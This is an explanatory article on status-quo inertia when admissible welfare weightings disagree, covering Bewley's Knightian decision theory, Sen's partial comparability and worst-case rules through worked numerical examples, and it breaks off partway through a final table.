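# Status-quo inertia: keeping what exists when admissible weightings disagree

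## When does a range of weights leave two options unranked?

Status-quo inertia is a rule for choosing between options when there are several defensible ways to weigh one person's welfare against another's, and these weightings rank the options differently. The rule is to keep what already exists unless an alternative is better on every weighting. The economist Truman Bewley stated it in 1986 for a related problem, in which the person choosing cannot settle on a single set of probabilities. An example with two people is enough to show when weightings rank options differently.

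Suppose the first person has welfare 10 and the second has welfare 4, or (10, 4) for short. The numbers stand for how well each life is going, on whatever measure one prefers. Give the first person's welfare a weight w and the second person's the remaining weight, 1 − w. The value of a distribution is then the weighted sum:

value = w × (first person's welfare) + (1 − w) × (second person's welfare)

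Suppose that reasonable people put w anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3 and that no argument narrows the range further. Each weight in that range is an admissible weighting.

Now someone proposes a policy that would turn (10, 4) into (7, 9). At w = 1/3 the policy raises the distribution's value from 6 to 8⅓, but at w = 2/3 it lowers it from 8 to 7⅔. The switch comes at w = 5/8, where the two distributions are worth the same. An option is unanimously better than another when it is better under every admissible weighting. Neither distribution is unanimously better here, and they are not equal under every admissible weighting, so they are unranked.

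A second policy would lead to (8, 9) instead. At w = 1/3 that is worth 8⅔ against 6, and at w = 2/3 it is worth 8⅓ against 8. It is unanimously better, meaning better at both ends of the range and at every weight between them. The move is not a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off, because the first person loses 2 units.

### How much gain makes up for a loss

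The same arithmetic gives a general test. If the first person loses L and the second gains G, the value changes by (1 − w)G − wL. This is smallest at the largest weight, w = 2/3, where it equals G/3 − 2L/3 and is above zero only if G is more than 2L. If the second person loses and the first gains, the least favourable weight is w = 1/3, and the condition is the same. So for this range, a change in which one person loses is unanimously better only if the other gains more than twice as much. The move to (7, 9) fails this test because the gain is 5 and the loss is 3, while the move to (8, 9) passes because the gain is the same but the loss is only 2.

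By the same calculation, a change is unanimously worse when the gain is less than half the loss. If the gain is anywhere from half the loss to twice the loss, inclusive, the two options are unranked. Suppose the first person drops from 10 to 7. The change is unanimously better if the second person ends up above 10 and unanimously worse if they end up below 5.5. Anywhere from 5.5 to 10, the two distributions are unranked. This band is wide, even though many people would consider the range of weights modest.

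Checking the two end weights is enough because the change in value is a straight-line function of w, so if it is above zero at both ends of the range, it is above zero everywhere between them. With more than two people, the admissible weightings may form a polygon or a solid with flat faces, and then checking the corners is enough.

The width of the range fixes how demanding the test is. For ranges centred on 1/2, the comparisons with (10, 4) come out like this:

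| Range of w | Gain needed per unit of loss | (7, 9) | (8, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 only | more than 1 | better | better |
| 2/5 to 3/5 | more than 1.5 | better | better |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | more than 2 | unranked | better |
| 1/4 to 3/4 | more than 3 | unranked | unranked |
| every weight strictly between 0 and 1 | no gain is enough | unranked | unranked |

With a single weight, any two distributions are either ranked or exactly equal. In the top row the ranking simply compares total welfare, 14 against 16 or 17. In the bottom row nothing but the Pareto ranking survives: one distribution is better than another only if it is a Pareto improvement on it. (If the range took in 0 and 1 themselves, even a gain to one person alone would fail, because at one of those weights that person's welfare would count for nothing.)

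### Sen and Aumann

Economists had long worked at the two extremes of that table, taking welfare to be either fully comparable between people or, following Lionel Robbins, not comparable at all. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, pointed out that people often make judgements that fit neither assumption, and worked out a continuum of assumptions between the two. Pivato (2010) gives the most accessible account of his model in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. In this model, social value is a weighted sum of individual welfare, and the weights may lie anywhere in a convex cone, a set that contains every mixture and every positive multiple of its members. In the two-person example, the cone contains all pairs of positive weights in which neither weight is more than twice the other. The resulting ranking is more complete than the Pareto ranking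 and less complete than the utilitarian one.

Such loose comparisons can settle lopsided cases. Sen (1999), in his Nobel lecture, used the burning of Rome as an example. Few people would hesitate to say that Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans together lost, even without an exact exchange rate between his welfare and theirs. Suppose that a million Romans each lose as much as Nero gains, and that his welfare may count for up to a thousand times any other Roman's. Even at the top of that range, their losses outweigh his gain a thousand times over. Sen concluded that rather limited comparability is quite often adequate for a social decision. Pivato lists public questions that he thinks crude comparisons can settle, such as whether to transfer wealth from the fabulously rich to the very poor, or whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a plague. A loss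 of 3 against a gain of 5 is much closer than these cases, and a good deal of ordinary policy probably looks more like that.

The two-person test looks only at gains and losses, the kind of comparison Pivato (2011) starts from in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains*, and ignores how well off each person was to begin with. A move from (4, 10) to (2, 15) also trades a loss of 2 for a gain of 5, so it passes just as (8, 9) did, although this time the poorer person loses. Someone who cares about inequality will want a different set of valuations. For the case where people disagree about how much inequality matters, Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, replace the range of weights with a set of concave functions, under which an extra unit of welfare adds no more, and may add less, when it goes to someone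 better off. The resulting ranking is also incomplete.

Earlier work on individual choice had already dropped the requirement that every pair of options be comparable. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person whose preferences over gambles meet a few axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of a single utility number. One of those axioms is completeness, which says that for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, built a parallel theory without it. He doubted completeness both as a description of people's preferences and as a standard for them. One of his theorems was false as stated, and Aumann (1964), under the same title, gave conditions under which it holds. One such condition is that a finite number of linear functions define the preference order.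 The two-person ranking meets this condition because the weighted sums at w = 1/3 and w = 2/3 fully define it.

### Unranked is not the same as equally good

An unranked pair differs from a tie, which requires two options to have the same value under every admissible weighting. In the two-person case, two different distributions never tie, because a change whose weighted sum is zero at two different weights must be zero for each person. Even (10, 4) and its mirror image, (4, 10), are unranked rather than tied.

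A small improvement shows that (7, 9) and (10, 4) are unranked rather than equally good. Adding a tenth of a unit to the first person's welfare in (7, 9) gives (7.1, 9), which is plainly better than (7, 9) because one person gains and nobody loses. If (7, 9) and (10, 4) were equally good, (7.1, 9) would also have to be better than (10, 4), but it isn't. The first person's loss is now 2.9, which counts as 5.8 when weighted double and still exceeds the second person's gain of 5. The first person's welfare has to rise above 7.5 before the new distribution is unanimously better than (10, 4).

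Philosophers use the same test on the choices of a single person. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe someone with no preference between bowling and a picnic who learns that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. The picnic is worse at the higher fare, but it seems odd to insist that this person must now go bowling. Bales and colleagues count two things as equal in value only if neither is better and every third thing compares in the same way with both. Since (7.1, 9) is better than (7, 9) but not better than (10, 4), those last two options are not equal in value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at this argument in 1954, Duncan Luce presented a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa, and Ruth Chang gave it its current name, the Small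 Improvement Argument.

Some philosophers reject this conclusion, holding that of any two options, either one is better or they are equal, and that we just don't know which. Others, including John Broome, attribute the problem to vagueness. On their view, "at least as good as" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and in those cases it is indeterminate which relation holds. Both replies have some force against the small-improvement test. Suppose one weight between 1/3 and 2/3 is correct, but nobody knows which. The extra tenth of a unit moves the switching point only from 0.625 to about 0.633, so anyone unsure about (7, 9) will be almost as unsure about (7.1, 9). The test rules out a known tie, but it can't show whether the range of weights reflects a real gap in value or only a gap in knowledge. Broome's argument for vagueness depends on a principle about comparatives that has drawn many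 counterexamples, and the dispute remains open. The acceptance test gives the same result on all of these views, because it picks out the changes that are better under every admissible weight.

### Choosing among undominated options

A chooser still has to do something when two options are unranked. Under one standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls optimization, a choice is justified only if the chosen option is at least as good as every other. Neither (10, 4) nor (7, 9) meets this standard, so choosing either would be unjustified. A weaker standard, which Sen called maximization, requires only that the chosen option not be worse than any other. In other words, the option must be undominated, meaning that no available option is unanimously better than it.

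That advice is sound, but it can rule out very little. If (8, 9) is available, it rules out both (10, 4) and (7, 9). But suppose (8, 9) is removed and three other options are added, so that the choice is between (10, 4), (9, 5.5), (7, 9), (6, 10) and (4, 10.5). Only (4, 10.5) is ruled out, because (6, 10) is unanimously better. The other four are undominated, and they range from a distribution that strongly favours the first person to one that clearly favours the second. When two people divide a fixed income, and each unit adds as much to one person's welfare as to the other's, no division is ruled out.

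Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences*, finds the same thing in public policy. When asked, people consistently rate the harm of a little more pollution far above the benefit of a little less. They have a range of trade-off rates rather than a single rate, so a wide range of environmental standards passes a cost-benefit test. He argues that economics is useless as a guide to policy when every policy counts as efficient.

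So the chooser needs something more than the ranking. They could pick arbitrarily, but Mandler warns that people who do this where they lack a preference put at risk the goals they can identify, such as greater wealth. He mentions two more disciplined strategies. The first is to take the safest option, the one whose worst case is best. Applied to the weights, this favours (7, 9), which is never worth less than 7⅔, over (10, 4), which is worth only 6 at w = 1/3. The second is to keep the status quo, the option against which the chooser tests the alternatives, until all the conflicting considerations favour a change.

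The second strategy is the inertia rule, which is to keep the status quo unless an alternative is better at every admissible weight. Suppose the status quo is (10, 4). Under this rule, we turn down a move to (7, 9), because it is worse at w = 2/3, but we move to (8, 9), even though the first person loses by it. If the status quo is instead (7, 9), we turn down a move to (10, 4), because at w = 1/3 the second person's loss of 5 counts double and outweighs the first person's gain of 3, but we still move to (8, 9).

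## What does Bewley's theory say?

Bewley motivated his theory partly with a puzzle about betting. Suppose two partners run a shop. They have seen the same figures and want the same profits, but they disagree about whether to open a second branch. In Bayesian decision theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, each partner has one probability for every event and picks the option with the highest expected value. If each set of probabilities leads to a single best decision, partners who decide differently must have different probabilities, and then there is some bet that both expect to gain from. Say one partner puts the chance that the neighbourhood will grow at 40% and the other at 55%. If the first sells the second a 47-cent ticket that pays $1 if the neighbourhood grows, the seller expects to gain 7 cents and the buyer 8.

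People often disagree in this way, but outside casinos and racetracks they rarely bet on it. One explanation is that each side suspects the other of secretly knowing more. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, found this hard to reconcile with people's usual fondness for their own decisions. He drew another explanation from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. The distinction makes no difference to a Bayesian, who maximises expected value either way. Bewley proposed that a person facing uncertainty has a set of probability distributions, and leaves the status quo only for something better under all of them.

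The paper first appeared in November 1986 as a discussion paper of the Cowles Foundation at Yale, and a journal published it in 2002 with minor editorial changes. Bewley did not claim that most of the mathematics was original, and traced it to Aumann and to statisticians including Cedric Smith. He thought the emphasis on inertia was new. He considered this assumption crucial and had not found it stated or defended anywhere.

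### The theorem

The theory starts with a finite list of states, exactly one of which will turn out to be the actual one. A gamble is a list of payoffs, one for each state, in units of utility. Bewley makes six assumptions about how a person ranks gambles:

1. Once the person knows that an event has happened, only the payoffs in the states that make up that event matter.
2. A gamble that pays at least as much as another in every state, and more in some state, is better.
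3. If x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z. No gamble is better than itself.
4. A gamble that is better than another stays better after a small enough change in its payoffs.
5. The person prefers y to z exactly when they prefer a lottery between y and some third gamble to a lottery, at the same odds, between z and that third gamble.
6. Some events have probabilities that everyone agrees on, such as the toss of a fair coin. The person treats a payoff of 1 on such an event as equivalent to a sure payoff equal to its probability.

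Bewley's theory does not assume completeness. Bewley kept the other assumptions even though he did not think they described people accurately and cited experiments against them. He thought they had some justification as standards, because expected values come close to what people actually receive when the probabilities are known and the lotteries repeat many times. He saw no comparable justification for completeness when the probabilities are unknown.

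His Theorem 1 is that a person whose preferences meet the six assumptions has a closed convex set Π of probability distributions such that

x is better than y exactly when E_π(x) > E_π(y) for every π in Π.

Here E_π(x) is the expected value of x under the distribution π. A convex set contains every mixture of its members, and a closed set contains its boundary. Every distribution in Π assigns the agreed probabilities to the agreed events and a positive probability to every state. The same formula, with conditional expectations, describes preferences after the person learns that an event has happened. If Π has only one member, the preference is complete and the theory reduces to the Bayesian one.

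Each distribution in Π is an admissible weighting, and "better" in the theorem means unanimously better. Some later authors replace "higher" with "at least as high". Nakamura and Yanagita (2025) do this in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* and describe the resulting preference as transitive but in general incomplete. A second theorem in Bewley's article starts from lotteries over outcomes and derives the utility numbers as well. It assumes that the person can rank any two lotteries within a single state, so all the incompleteness comes from not knowing how likely the states are.

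### Why the theorem holds

The proof reduces comparing pairs of gambles to checking whether a gamble belongs to one set. Let K be the set of gambles that the person prefers to nothing, meaning a payoff of zero in every state. Suppose the person prefers y to z. Mixing each half and half with −z, the gamble that pays the negative of z in every state, turns y into half of y − z and turns z into nothing. By the fifth assumption, the person therefore prefers half of y − z to nothing. Applying the same assumption again, with nothing as the gamble mixed in, shows that they prefer y − z to nothing. Each step also works in reverse, so the person prefers y to z exactly when y − z is in K.

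The assumptions also make K an open convex cone. It is a convex cone because it contains every positive multiple of each of its members and every mixture of any two. It is open because a small enough change to a gamble in K never takes it out of K. Under the same assumptions, K contains every gamble that has a gain in some state and no loss in any, but not the gamble that pays nothing.

For any gamble outside K, the separating hyperplane theorem guarantees a flat surface through zero (a line when there are two states, a plane when there are three) with all of K on one side and the outside gamble on the other side or on the surface itself. This surface corresponds to a list of coefficients, one for each state. The sum of a gamble's payoffs, weighted by these coefficients, is positive for every gamble in K and zero or negative for the outside gamble. Each coefficient must be positive because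 K contains the gamble that pays 1 in that state and nothing in the others. Scaled to add up to one, the coefficients form a probability distribution. Π is the set of all distributions that give every gamble in K a positive expected value, so a gamble is in K exactly when its expected value is positive under every distribution in Π.

With two states, Bewley could show the whole theory in a diagram. Two straight lines run through the status quo, with slopes set by the highest and lowest probabilities of the first state, and gambles above both lines are better than the status quo. For a Bayesian, the two lines coincide. Bewley added that economic applications mostly need only half of the theorem, namely that a better gamble has a higher expected value under every distribution. He thought the converse was of little interest in those applications.

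### Two assumptions about behaviour

Nothing so far settles what the person does with an unranked pair. Bewley added two assumptions for that purpose. One is maximality: the person follows an undominated plan. The other is inertia: if a new option turns up by surprise, the person changes plan only if the new plan is better than the old one under every distribution in Π. The status quo in this version is the plan the person already had. (He gave two further versions, which identify the starting point differently.)

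*Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) gives a medical example in which an established treatment is the status quo and a new treatment is the alternative. A doctor who follows Bewley's rule switches to the new treatment only if it has the higher expected benefit under every probability distribution she finds acceptable.

"Inertia is an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality," Bewley wrote. He granted that a decision maker who chose a plan unranked with the initial position would be just as rational as one who chose only plans better than it. He proved that under certain conditions, including a kind of independence between new choices and old ones, some plan is both undominated and inert. A person can then show inertia without passing up a plan that is better under every distribution.

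The claim of consistency depends on what Bewley meant by rational. He called people rational if they do the best they can, using reason and all available information, to further their own interests and values. He contrasted this with a looser usage, on which all behaviour counts as maximising some preference. On his definition, a person's preferences explain only some of their choices. Someone can rationally stay with one undominated option or move to another, even if they express a strong liking for it. An economist therefore can't predict a decision from the preferences alone. Bewley conceded that this might be a defect, though he suspected that the indeterminacy was real. He also claimed that inertia protects a person with incomplete preferences against money pumps.

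### Prices and bets

Suppose the stakes are small enough that utility rises in step with money, and that the first partner accepts any probability π from 0.3 to 0.5 that the neighbourhood will grow. Buying the $1 ticket at price p has an expected value of π − p, which is positive across the whole range only if p is below 30 cents. Selling it has an expected value of p − π, so p must be above 50 cents. Between those prices, the two assumptions imply that the partner neither buys nor sells. The gap between the prices is as wide as the range of probabilities. A Bayesian with a probability of 0.4 would buy at any price below 40 cents and sell at any price above it.

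Suppose the second partner's range runs from 0.4 to 0.7. The midpoints of the two ranges are then 0.4 and 0.55, the same figures that led to a bet at the start. But now the partners don't bet, because the second buys only below 40 cents and the first sells only above 50. They can't trade in the other direction either, since the first buys only below 30 cents and the second sells only above 70. Two people bet only if one person's lowest probability exceeds the other's highest. If the second partner's range were 0.6 to 0.8, both would accept any price between 50 and 60 cents.

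The partners may decide differently even when they accept the same probabilities. Suppose both put the probability of neighbourhood growth between 0.3 and 0.5. A second branch is worth 6 if the neighbourhood grows and nothing if it doesn't, while refitting the old shop is worth 2.5 either way. The branch's expected value ranges from 1.8 to 3, so neither project ranks above the other, though both are better than doing nothing. One partner can favour the branch and the other the refit, yet no bet between them has a positive expected value for both at every probability in that range. A Bayesian observer who inferred from their decisions that their probabilities differed would be wrong.

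The same calculation shows why people in the theory are cautious. Consider a gamble that wins G if the neighbourhood grows and loses L if it doesn't. Its expected value, πG − (1 − π)L, is lowest when π, the probability of growth, is at its minimum of 0.3. The person therefore accepts only if 0.3G is more than 0.7L, which weights the gain by its lowest probability and the loss by its highest. A gamble that wins 5 or loses 2 passes this test, because 1.5 is more than 1.4. One that wins 3 or loses 2 fails, because 0.9 is less than 1.4, even though its expected value is positive at a probability of 0.5.

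One sentence in the 2002 article reverses this, weighting gains by the upper probability and losses by the lower. This must be a slip, because the weighting is described as conservative in the next sentence, and the reversed weighting is reckless. A person who used it would accept a chance to win 3 or lose 2, with a weighted gain of 1.5 against a weighted loss of 1, and would also accept the other side of the same bet, with 1.4 against 0.9. The reversed test belongs to a different theory, which Lehrer and Teper studied in 2011 as justifiable preferences. In that theory, one option is at least as good as another if at least one distribution in the set makes it so. Nakamura and Yanagita treat this as the opposite of Bewley's theory, since these preferences are complete but not always transitive.

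### The worst-case alternative

A person with a set of probabilities does not have to leave any pair unranked. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in work that appeared in 1989, gave each gamble the lowest expected value it has under any distribution in the set:

value of x = the minimum of E_π(x) over all π in Π.

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's "Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior", every gamble gets a number, so the ranking is complete. The paper keeps the completeness assumption and weakens independence, which says that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change how they rank. The paper requires this only when the third gamble is a sure payoff.

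Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, give an example of why one might want this weakening. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities of two states may regard the gambles (1, 0) and (0, 1) as equally good. Mixing each half and half with (1, 0) leaves the first unchanged but turns the second into a sure payoff of 1/2. A cautious person can reasonably prefer the sure payoff, which violates the original assumption.

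The inertia rule takes the difference in expected utility between an alternative and the status quo under each distribution, and uses the worst one. The worst-case rule instead finds the lowest expected utility of each option, possibly under different distributions, and compares the two. Suppose two farmers can insure each other by pooling their harvests. One harvests 10 in a wet year and 2 in a dry one, and the other the reverse, so pooling would give each of them 6 every year. Let utility be the square root of the harvest, so that both dislike risk, and let both accept any probability of a wet year from 0.3 to 0.7. Pooling gives each farmer a utility of 2.45, while each farmer's own harvest has an expected utility of only 1.94 at the least favourable probability. Two farmers who follow the worst-case rule therefore pool.

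Inert farmers with the same beliefs keep their own harvests. At a probability of 0.7 for the good year, each farmer's own harvest has an expected utility of 2.64, which is higher than that of pooling. They also reject smaller swaps. Each would want more than 1.04 units in the bad year for every unit given up in the good year, so no exchange rate suits both. This happens only when uncertainty is large. With a range from 0.45 to 0.55, a farmer's own harvest has an expected utility of at most 2.38, and inert farmers pool too.

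Dana and Riedel (2010), in *Intertemporal Equilibria with Knightian Uncertainty*, found the same pattern in a market with many periods. Their two traders have exactly opposite incomes, each with a risky part, whose probabilities both traders know, and an uncertain part. Worst-case traders insure both parts fully. Inert traders insure the risky part, but if the uncertainty is large enough, full insurance is no longer an equilibrium. In one equilibrium they leave the uncertain part wholly uninsured, because each has some optimistic distribution under which the uncertain income is too good to give up. With incomplete preferences but no inertia assumption, full insurance is still one of many equilibria. Rigotti and Shannon (2005), in *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets*, had already shown for a simpler market that Bewley's preferences leave equilibrium prices and allocations indeterminate,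 and had given conditions under which some assets go untraded.

The two rules can share a single set of probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, Bewley's ranking describes choices a person can convince others are right, and the worst-case ranking describes choices others can't convince the person are wrong. To get from the first ranking to the second, they assume, among other conditions, that a person takes a sure payoff unless an uncertain gamble is demonstrably at least as good. So worst-case choice also has a default, which is the sure payoff. When harvest and pool are unranked, the worst-case farmer takes the pool because its payoff is certain, while the inert farmer keeps the harvest.

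### What Bewley hoped to explain

Bewley developed the theory to explain fixed wages, layoffs and rigid long-term contracts. He had first tried to explain them by risk aversion and by one side knowing more than the other, but those attempts ended in what he called "exasperation and defeat".

Bewley sketched an explanation of how wages are set. In it, a firm's owners and employees have agreed on what would be a fair division of the gains from working together. But the firm's prospects are so hard to judge that even honest people with the same information can disagree about what the agreement implies. No outsider can say who is right, so each side can exaggerate. Strikes and lockouts penalize exaggeration but make bargaining expensive, and Bewley argued that the vaguer the agreement's implications, the greater the expense. Both sides therefore have reason to keep contracts simple and bargain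 seldom. They might set each new wage by adjusting the old one for productivity and the cost of living.

The theory would explain missing insurance markets more directly, since that explanation needs only the gap between buying and selling prices. Bewley also thought the theory might explain why shops set prices by a fixed mark-up, why many investors hold so few different shares, and who becomes an entrepreneur. On his account, an entrepreneur is someone with a smaller set of probabilities, who therefore finds more ventures acceptable. He presented all this as speculation. He said explaining such facts would not make the theory a true description of people, and he outlined an experiment that might test it.

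### From states to people

Bewley's article is about one person's gambles and does not mention welfare weights. But the proof treats a gamble as a list of numbers, and a distribution of welfare is also a list of numbers. The terms correspond like this:

| Choice under uncertainty | Choice between distributions |
|---|---|
| a state | a person |
| the payoff in that state | that person's welfare |
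| the probability of that state | the weight on that person's welfare |
| expected value | weighted sum of welfare |
| a sure payoff | equal welfare for everyone |

The part of the theorem used here requires only the second to fifth assumptions. If a ranking of welfare distributions meets them, there is a closed convex set of weightings such that one distribution is better than another exactly when its weighted sum is higher under every weighting in the set. Bewley derives the weightings from conditions on the ranking, whereas Sen started with a set of weightings and derived a ranking.

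When the ranking is complete, a single weighting is enough. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010) shows that if a complete and continuous social ranking meets a Pareto condition and an invariance condition, it compares distributions by one weighted sum. The proof, like Bewley's, uses a hyperplane. Without completeness, there can be many hyperplanes instead of one.

The assumptions are stronger than they look when applied to people instead of states. The second becomes the principle that a Pareto improvement is always better. Together with the fourth, it implies that giving one person an extra unit is still better if another person's loss is small enough. The theorem therefore does not cover the view that no gain to one person can ever make up for a loss to another. The assumptions also imply that every admissible weighting gives each person a weight above some positive minimum.

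The assumption about lotteries is the one an egalitarian will reject, because it makes the ranking ignore how well off each person was to begin with. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) now represent the welfare of two people, someone may think it makes no difference which of them has the single unit, and still think it better for each to have half. The reason is now a concern for equality, rather than caution about uncertainty as in the original example. The set of weightings can't express that concern unless the welfare scale already builds it in.

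The worst-case rule changes meaning in the same way, because a sure payoff corresponds to an equal distribution. With weights from 1/3 to 2/3, the distributions (10, 4) and (7, 7) are unranked. The worst-case rule picks (7, 7), which is worth 7 under every weighting, while (10, 4) can be worth as little as 6. If (10, 4) is the status quo, the inertia rule keeps it. If all weights are admissible, including zero, the worst-case value of a distribution is the welfare of the worst-off person.

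People can also supply the probabilities in the theory. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) discusses a group whose members each have their own beliefs. If the group prefers one option to another only when every member does, then under suitable conditions it behaves like a single person with Bewley's preferences, whose set Π contains the members' distributions and all mixtures of them. The range here comes from the members' own disagreement about the facts, whereas in the welfare version it comes from disagreement about how much each person who gains or loses should count.

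If weights replace probabilities, Bewley's inertia assumption becomes the inertia rule for distributions of welfare. It is still an extra assumption, and the theorem about weightings does not support it. Bewley defended it as compatible with a person's pursuit of their own interests. In his theory, the person who turns down a gamble gives up its possible gains and also avoids its possible losses. But when people apply the inertia rule to reject a change that would help one person and harm another, the person who misses the gain is not the one who avoids the loss.

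## What counts as the status quo, and what replaces it?

The inertia rule gives no advice until someone says what the status quo is. Take (10, 4) again, and suppose that part of the second person's welfare comes from a subsidy that is about to expire. If nobody acts, the distribution will become (11, 3). The government has also adopted a plan for a reform that would lead to (7, 9). With weights from 1/3 to 2/3, each of these three distributions is unranked against the other two. "Keeping what exists" could mean renewing the subsidy to stay at (10, 4), letting it expire, or going ahead with the reform. It depends on whether the status quo is the present state of affairs, a course of inaction or a plan. (Designers of low-impact AI face a similar question when they choose a baseline.)

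Bewley ran into this problem in his own theory. In standard decision theory, a person starts life by choosing a plan for everything that might happen. Every later decision is a step in that plan, so it is hard to say which part of the plan is the status quo. Bewley offered three versions of inertia, each with its own answer.

### Surprises and expected options

The first version deals with surprises, and its status quo is the plan the person already has. Someone who plans to sell their house in the spring and gets an unexpected offer in the autumn compares the offer with selling in the spring, not with keeping the house. If they accept, the new plan becomes the status quo for the next surprise.

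A surprise here means an event to which the person had given zero probability. Bewley saw nothing irrational in assumptions that turn out false, unless there was good reason to doubt them. But the condition is strict, and he noted that people offered a series of lotteries in an experiment would surely expect another one after the first. Legislators, too, know that new bills will keep coming, even if they can't say which.

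In the second version, people can expect new options. Each period brings its own set of new actions, and one of them is to ignore the rest. The status quo is the plan with the new actions left out. A plan is inert if it adopts a new action only when doing so is better, under every admissible distribution, than following the same plan without that action.

An inert plan can be bad. Suppose the probability that a neighbourhood will grow lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and a person expects to be offered two bets. The first wins 3 if the neighbourhood grows and loses 2 if it doesn't, and the second has these payoffs reversed. Each has an expected value of −0.5 at one end of the range, so an inert person refuses both. Yet taking both guarantees a gain of 1, so refusing both, the only inert plan, is dominated.

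Bewley's Theorem 3 gives conditions under which this can't happen. The total payoff must be the sum of the payoffs from each period's actions, and the payoff from one period's actions must not depend on what the person does in another. What the person has learned by the time an option arrives must give no information about its payoff. It must also be possible to combine any admissible probabilities for one period's payoffs with any admissible probabilities for another's, in a joint distribution that treats them as independent. Under these conditions, and a technical one about telling states apart by their payoffs, some plan is both inert and undominated.

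The proof builds the plan one period at a time. If ignoring a period's new actions is undominated, the plan ignores them. Otherwise it takes an undominated course of action that is better than ignoring them under every distribution. For each period, some admissible distribution makes the plan's choice the best available. Independence allows these distributions to be joined into one under which no other plan has a higher total, so no other plan can be better under every admissible distribution. The two bets on the neighbourhood break the independence condition because a low probability for one is a high probability for the other. If the second bet had been on an unrelated event, both probabilities could have been 0.3 at once, and refusing both bets would have been undominated.

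The condition has a counterpart for welfare. Suppose nobody may count for more than twice as much as anyone else, and each proposal affects a separate group of people. For every proposal the inertia rule rejects, some admissible weights within its group make the proposal do no good. If each group's weights are scaled to lie between 1 and 2, they combine into a single admissible weighting under which no other package of proposals does better. So judging these proposals one at a time never produces a dominated package. It can when proposals affect the same people. With weights from 1/3 to 2/3, the rule rejects a policy that raises the first person's welfare by 3 and lowers the second's by 2, and also rejects its mirror image, although the two together would leave each person 1 better off.

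### Plans that leave something out

The third version is for people who can't plan for everything. Someone who hasn't planned how to respond to a new option takes it up only if doing so is an improvement, judged from the moment they become aware of it. This applies even if they could have foreseen the option but never thought about it.

Bewley used an example about insurance to show that unlikely options aren't safe to ignore. A person divides spending between period 0 and period 2, and spending x in either period gives a utility of log(1 + x). Income arrives only in period 2 and is either 3 or 5. The person puts the probability of the low income between 1/6 and 1/3, and can borrow in period 0 without interest. In period 1, with some small probability α, an insurer will offer 2 units in the low-income state for every unit given up in the high-income state.

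If the person ignores the insurer and borrows 2, they will have 1 to spend in period 2 if income is low and 3 if it is high. When the probability of low income is 1/3, borrowing slightly more would increase utility now at a rate of 1/3 and reduce later expected utility at a rate of (1/3 × 1/2) + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/3. So 2 is the best loan at that probability, and it is undominated as long as insurance is ignored.

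An insurer then offers a small amount of insurance, which raises utility by 1/2 per unit if income is low and lowers it by 1/8 per unit if income is high. If the probability of low income is 1/6, buying gives an expected net loss of 1/48 per unit, and if it is 1/3, an expected net gain of 1/12. Buying is therefore unranked against not buying, and an inert person refuses the insurance.

A person who had thought about insurance from the start could have borrowed slightly more and planned to buy the same amount of insurance if it was offered. The insurance would then cover the extra repayment in the low-income state. The table gives the change in utility per unit, for very small changes from a loan of 2:

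| Change | Probability of low income 1/6 | Probability of low income 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Loan stays at 2, person buys insurance | −1/48 | +1/12 |
| Person borrows more and insures | +1/48 | +1/12 |
| Person borrows more, insurer never comes | +1/24 | 0 |

The new plan's expected gain is an average of the last two rows, weighted by α and 1 − α. It is positive at both ends of the range however small α is, so it is positive everywhere in between. For example, if α is 0.1, then under every admissible probability it is better to borrow 2.05 and buy 0.05 units of insurance if offered than to borrow 2 and refuse the insurance. The plan gains across the whole range because the extra borrowing helps most when low income is unlikely and the insurance helps most when it is likely.

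Bewley thought that a person who had chosen the loan using a probability below 1/3 could rationally plan to refuse insurance if α was small enough, but this is true only for the largest loans. Every loan from 2 to about 2.20 is undominated if we ignore insurance, but every loan from 2 to about 2.17 is dominated when combined with a plan to refuse insurance, whatever the value of α. For example, a loan of 2.1 is best at a probability of about 1/4, but if α is 0.1, borrowing 2.12 and planning to buy 0.1 units of insurance is better than borrowing 2.1 and planning to refuse it, under every admissible probability.

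By period 1 the loan is fixed and insurance is worse at a probability of 1/6, so refusing it is not a mistake. The mistake was to decide on the loan as if later choices were irrelevant to it. When inertia is applied one decision at a time, every refusal can pass the test even though the whole sequence is worse, under every admissible probability, than another that was available at the start. Applying the test to whole plans would avoid this, but people would then have to think of the later options in advance.

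Bewley relied on the fact that no one can write out a plan for a whole lifetime. He thought more computing power wouldn't help, because people lack the imagination. They work with rough plans and rules of thumb instead, and he suggested they might keep such a rule until it leads to a dominated choice. Inertia then simplifies life because plans change less often, and he concluded that there "seems to be little more that one can say."

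He also thought this loose version was probably the one to use when applying the theory. So the version that covers the most cases has the weakest defence, mainly that it is convenient. That defence seems reasonable for someone arranging their own affairs, but it is less persuasive for a government that reviews taxes and benefits every year and can easily foresee that this year's decision will become next year's status quo.

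### Choosing among several improvements

Even with a settled status quo, the inertia rule may not identify a single option. Take (10, 4) as the status quo and add three alternatives:

| Distribution | Value at w = 1/3 | Value at w = 2/3 | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 4), the status quo | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| (9.5, 7) | 7.83 | 8.67 | 16.5 |
| (8, 9) | 8.67 | 8.33 | 17 |
| (5, 13) | 10.33 | 7.67 | 18 |

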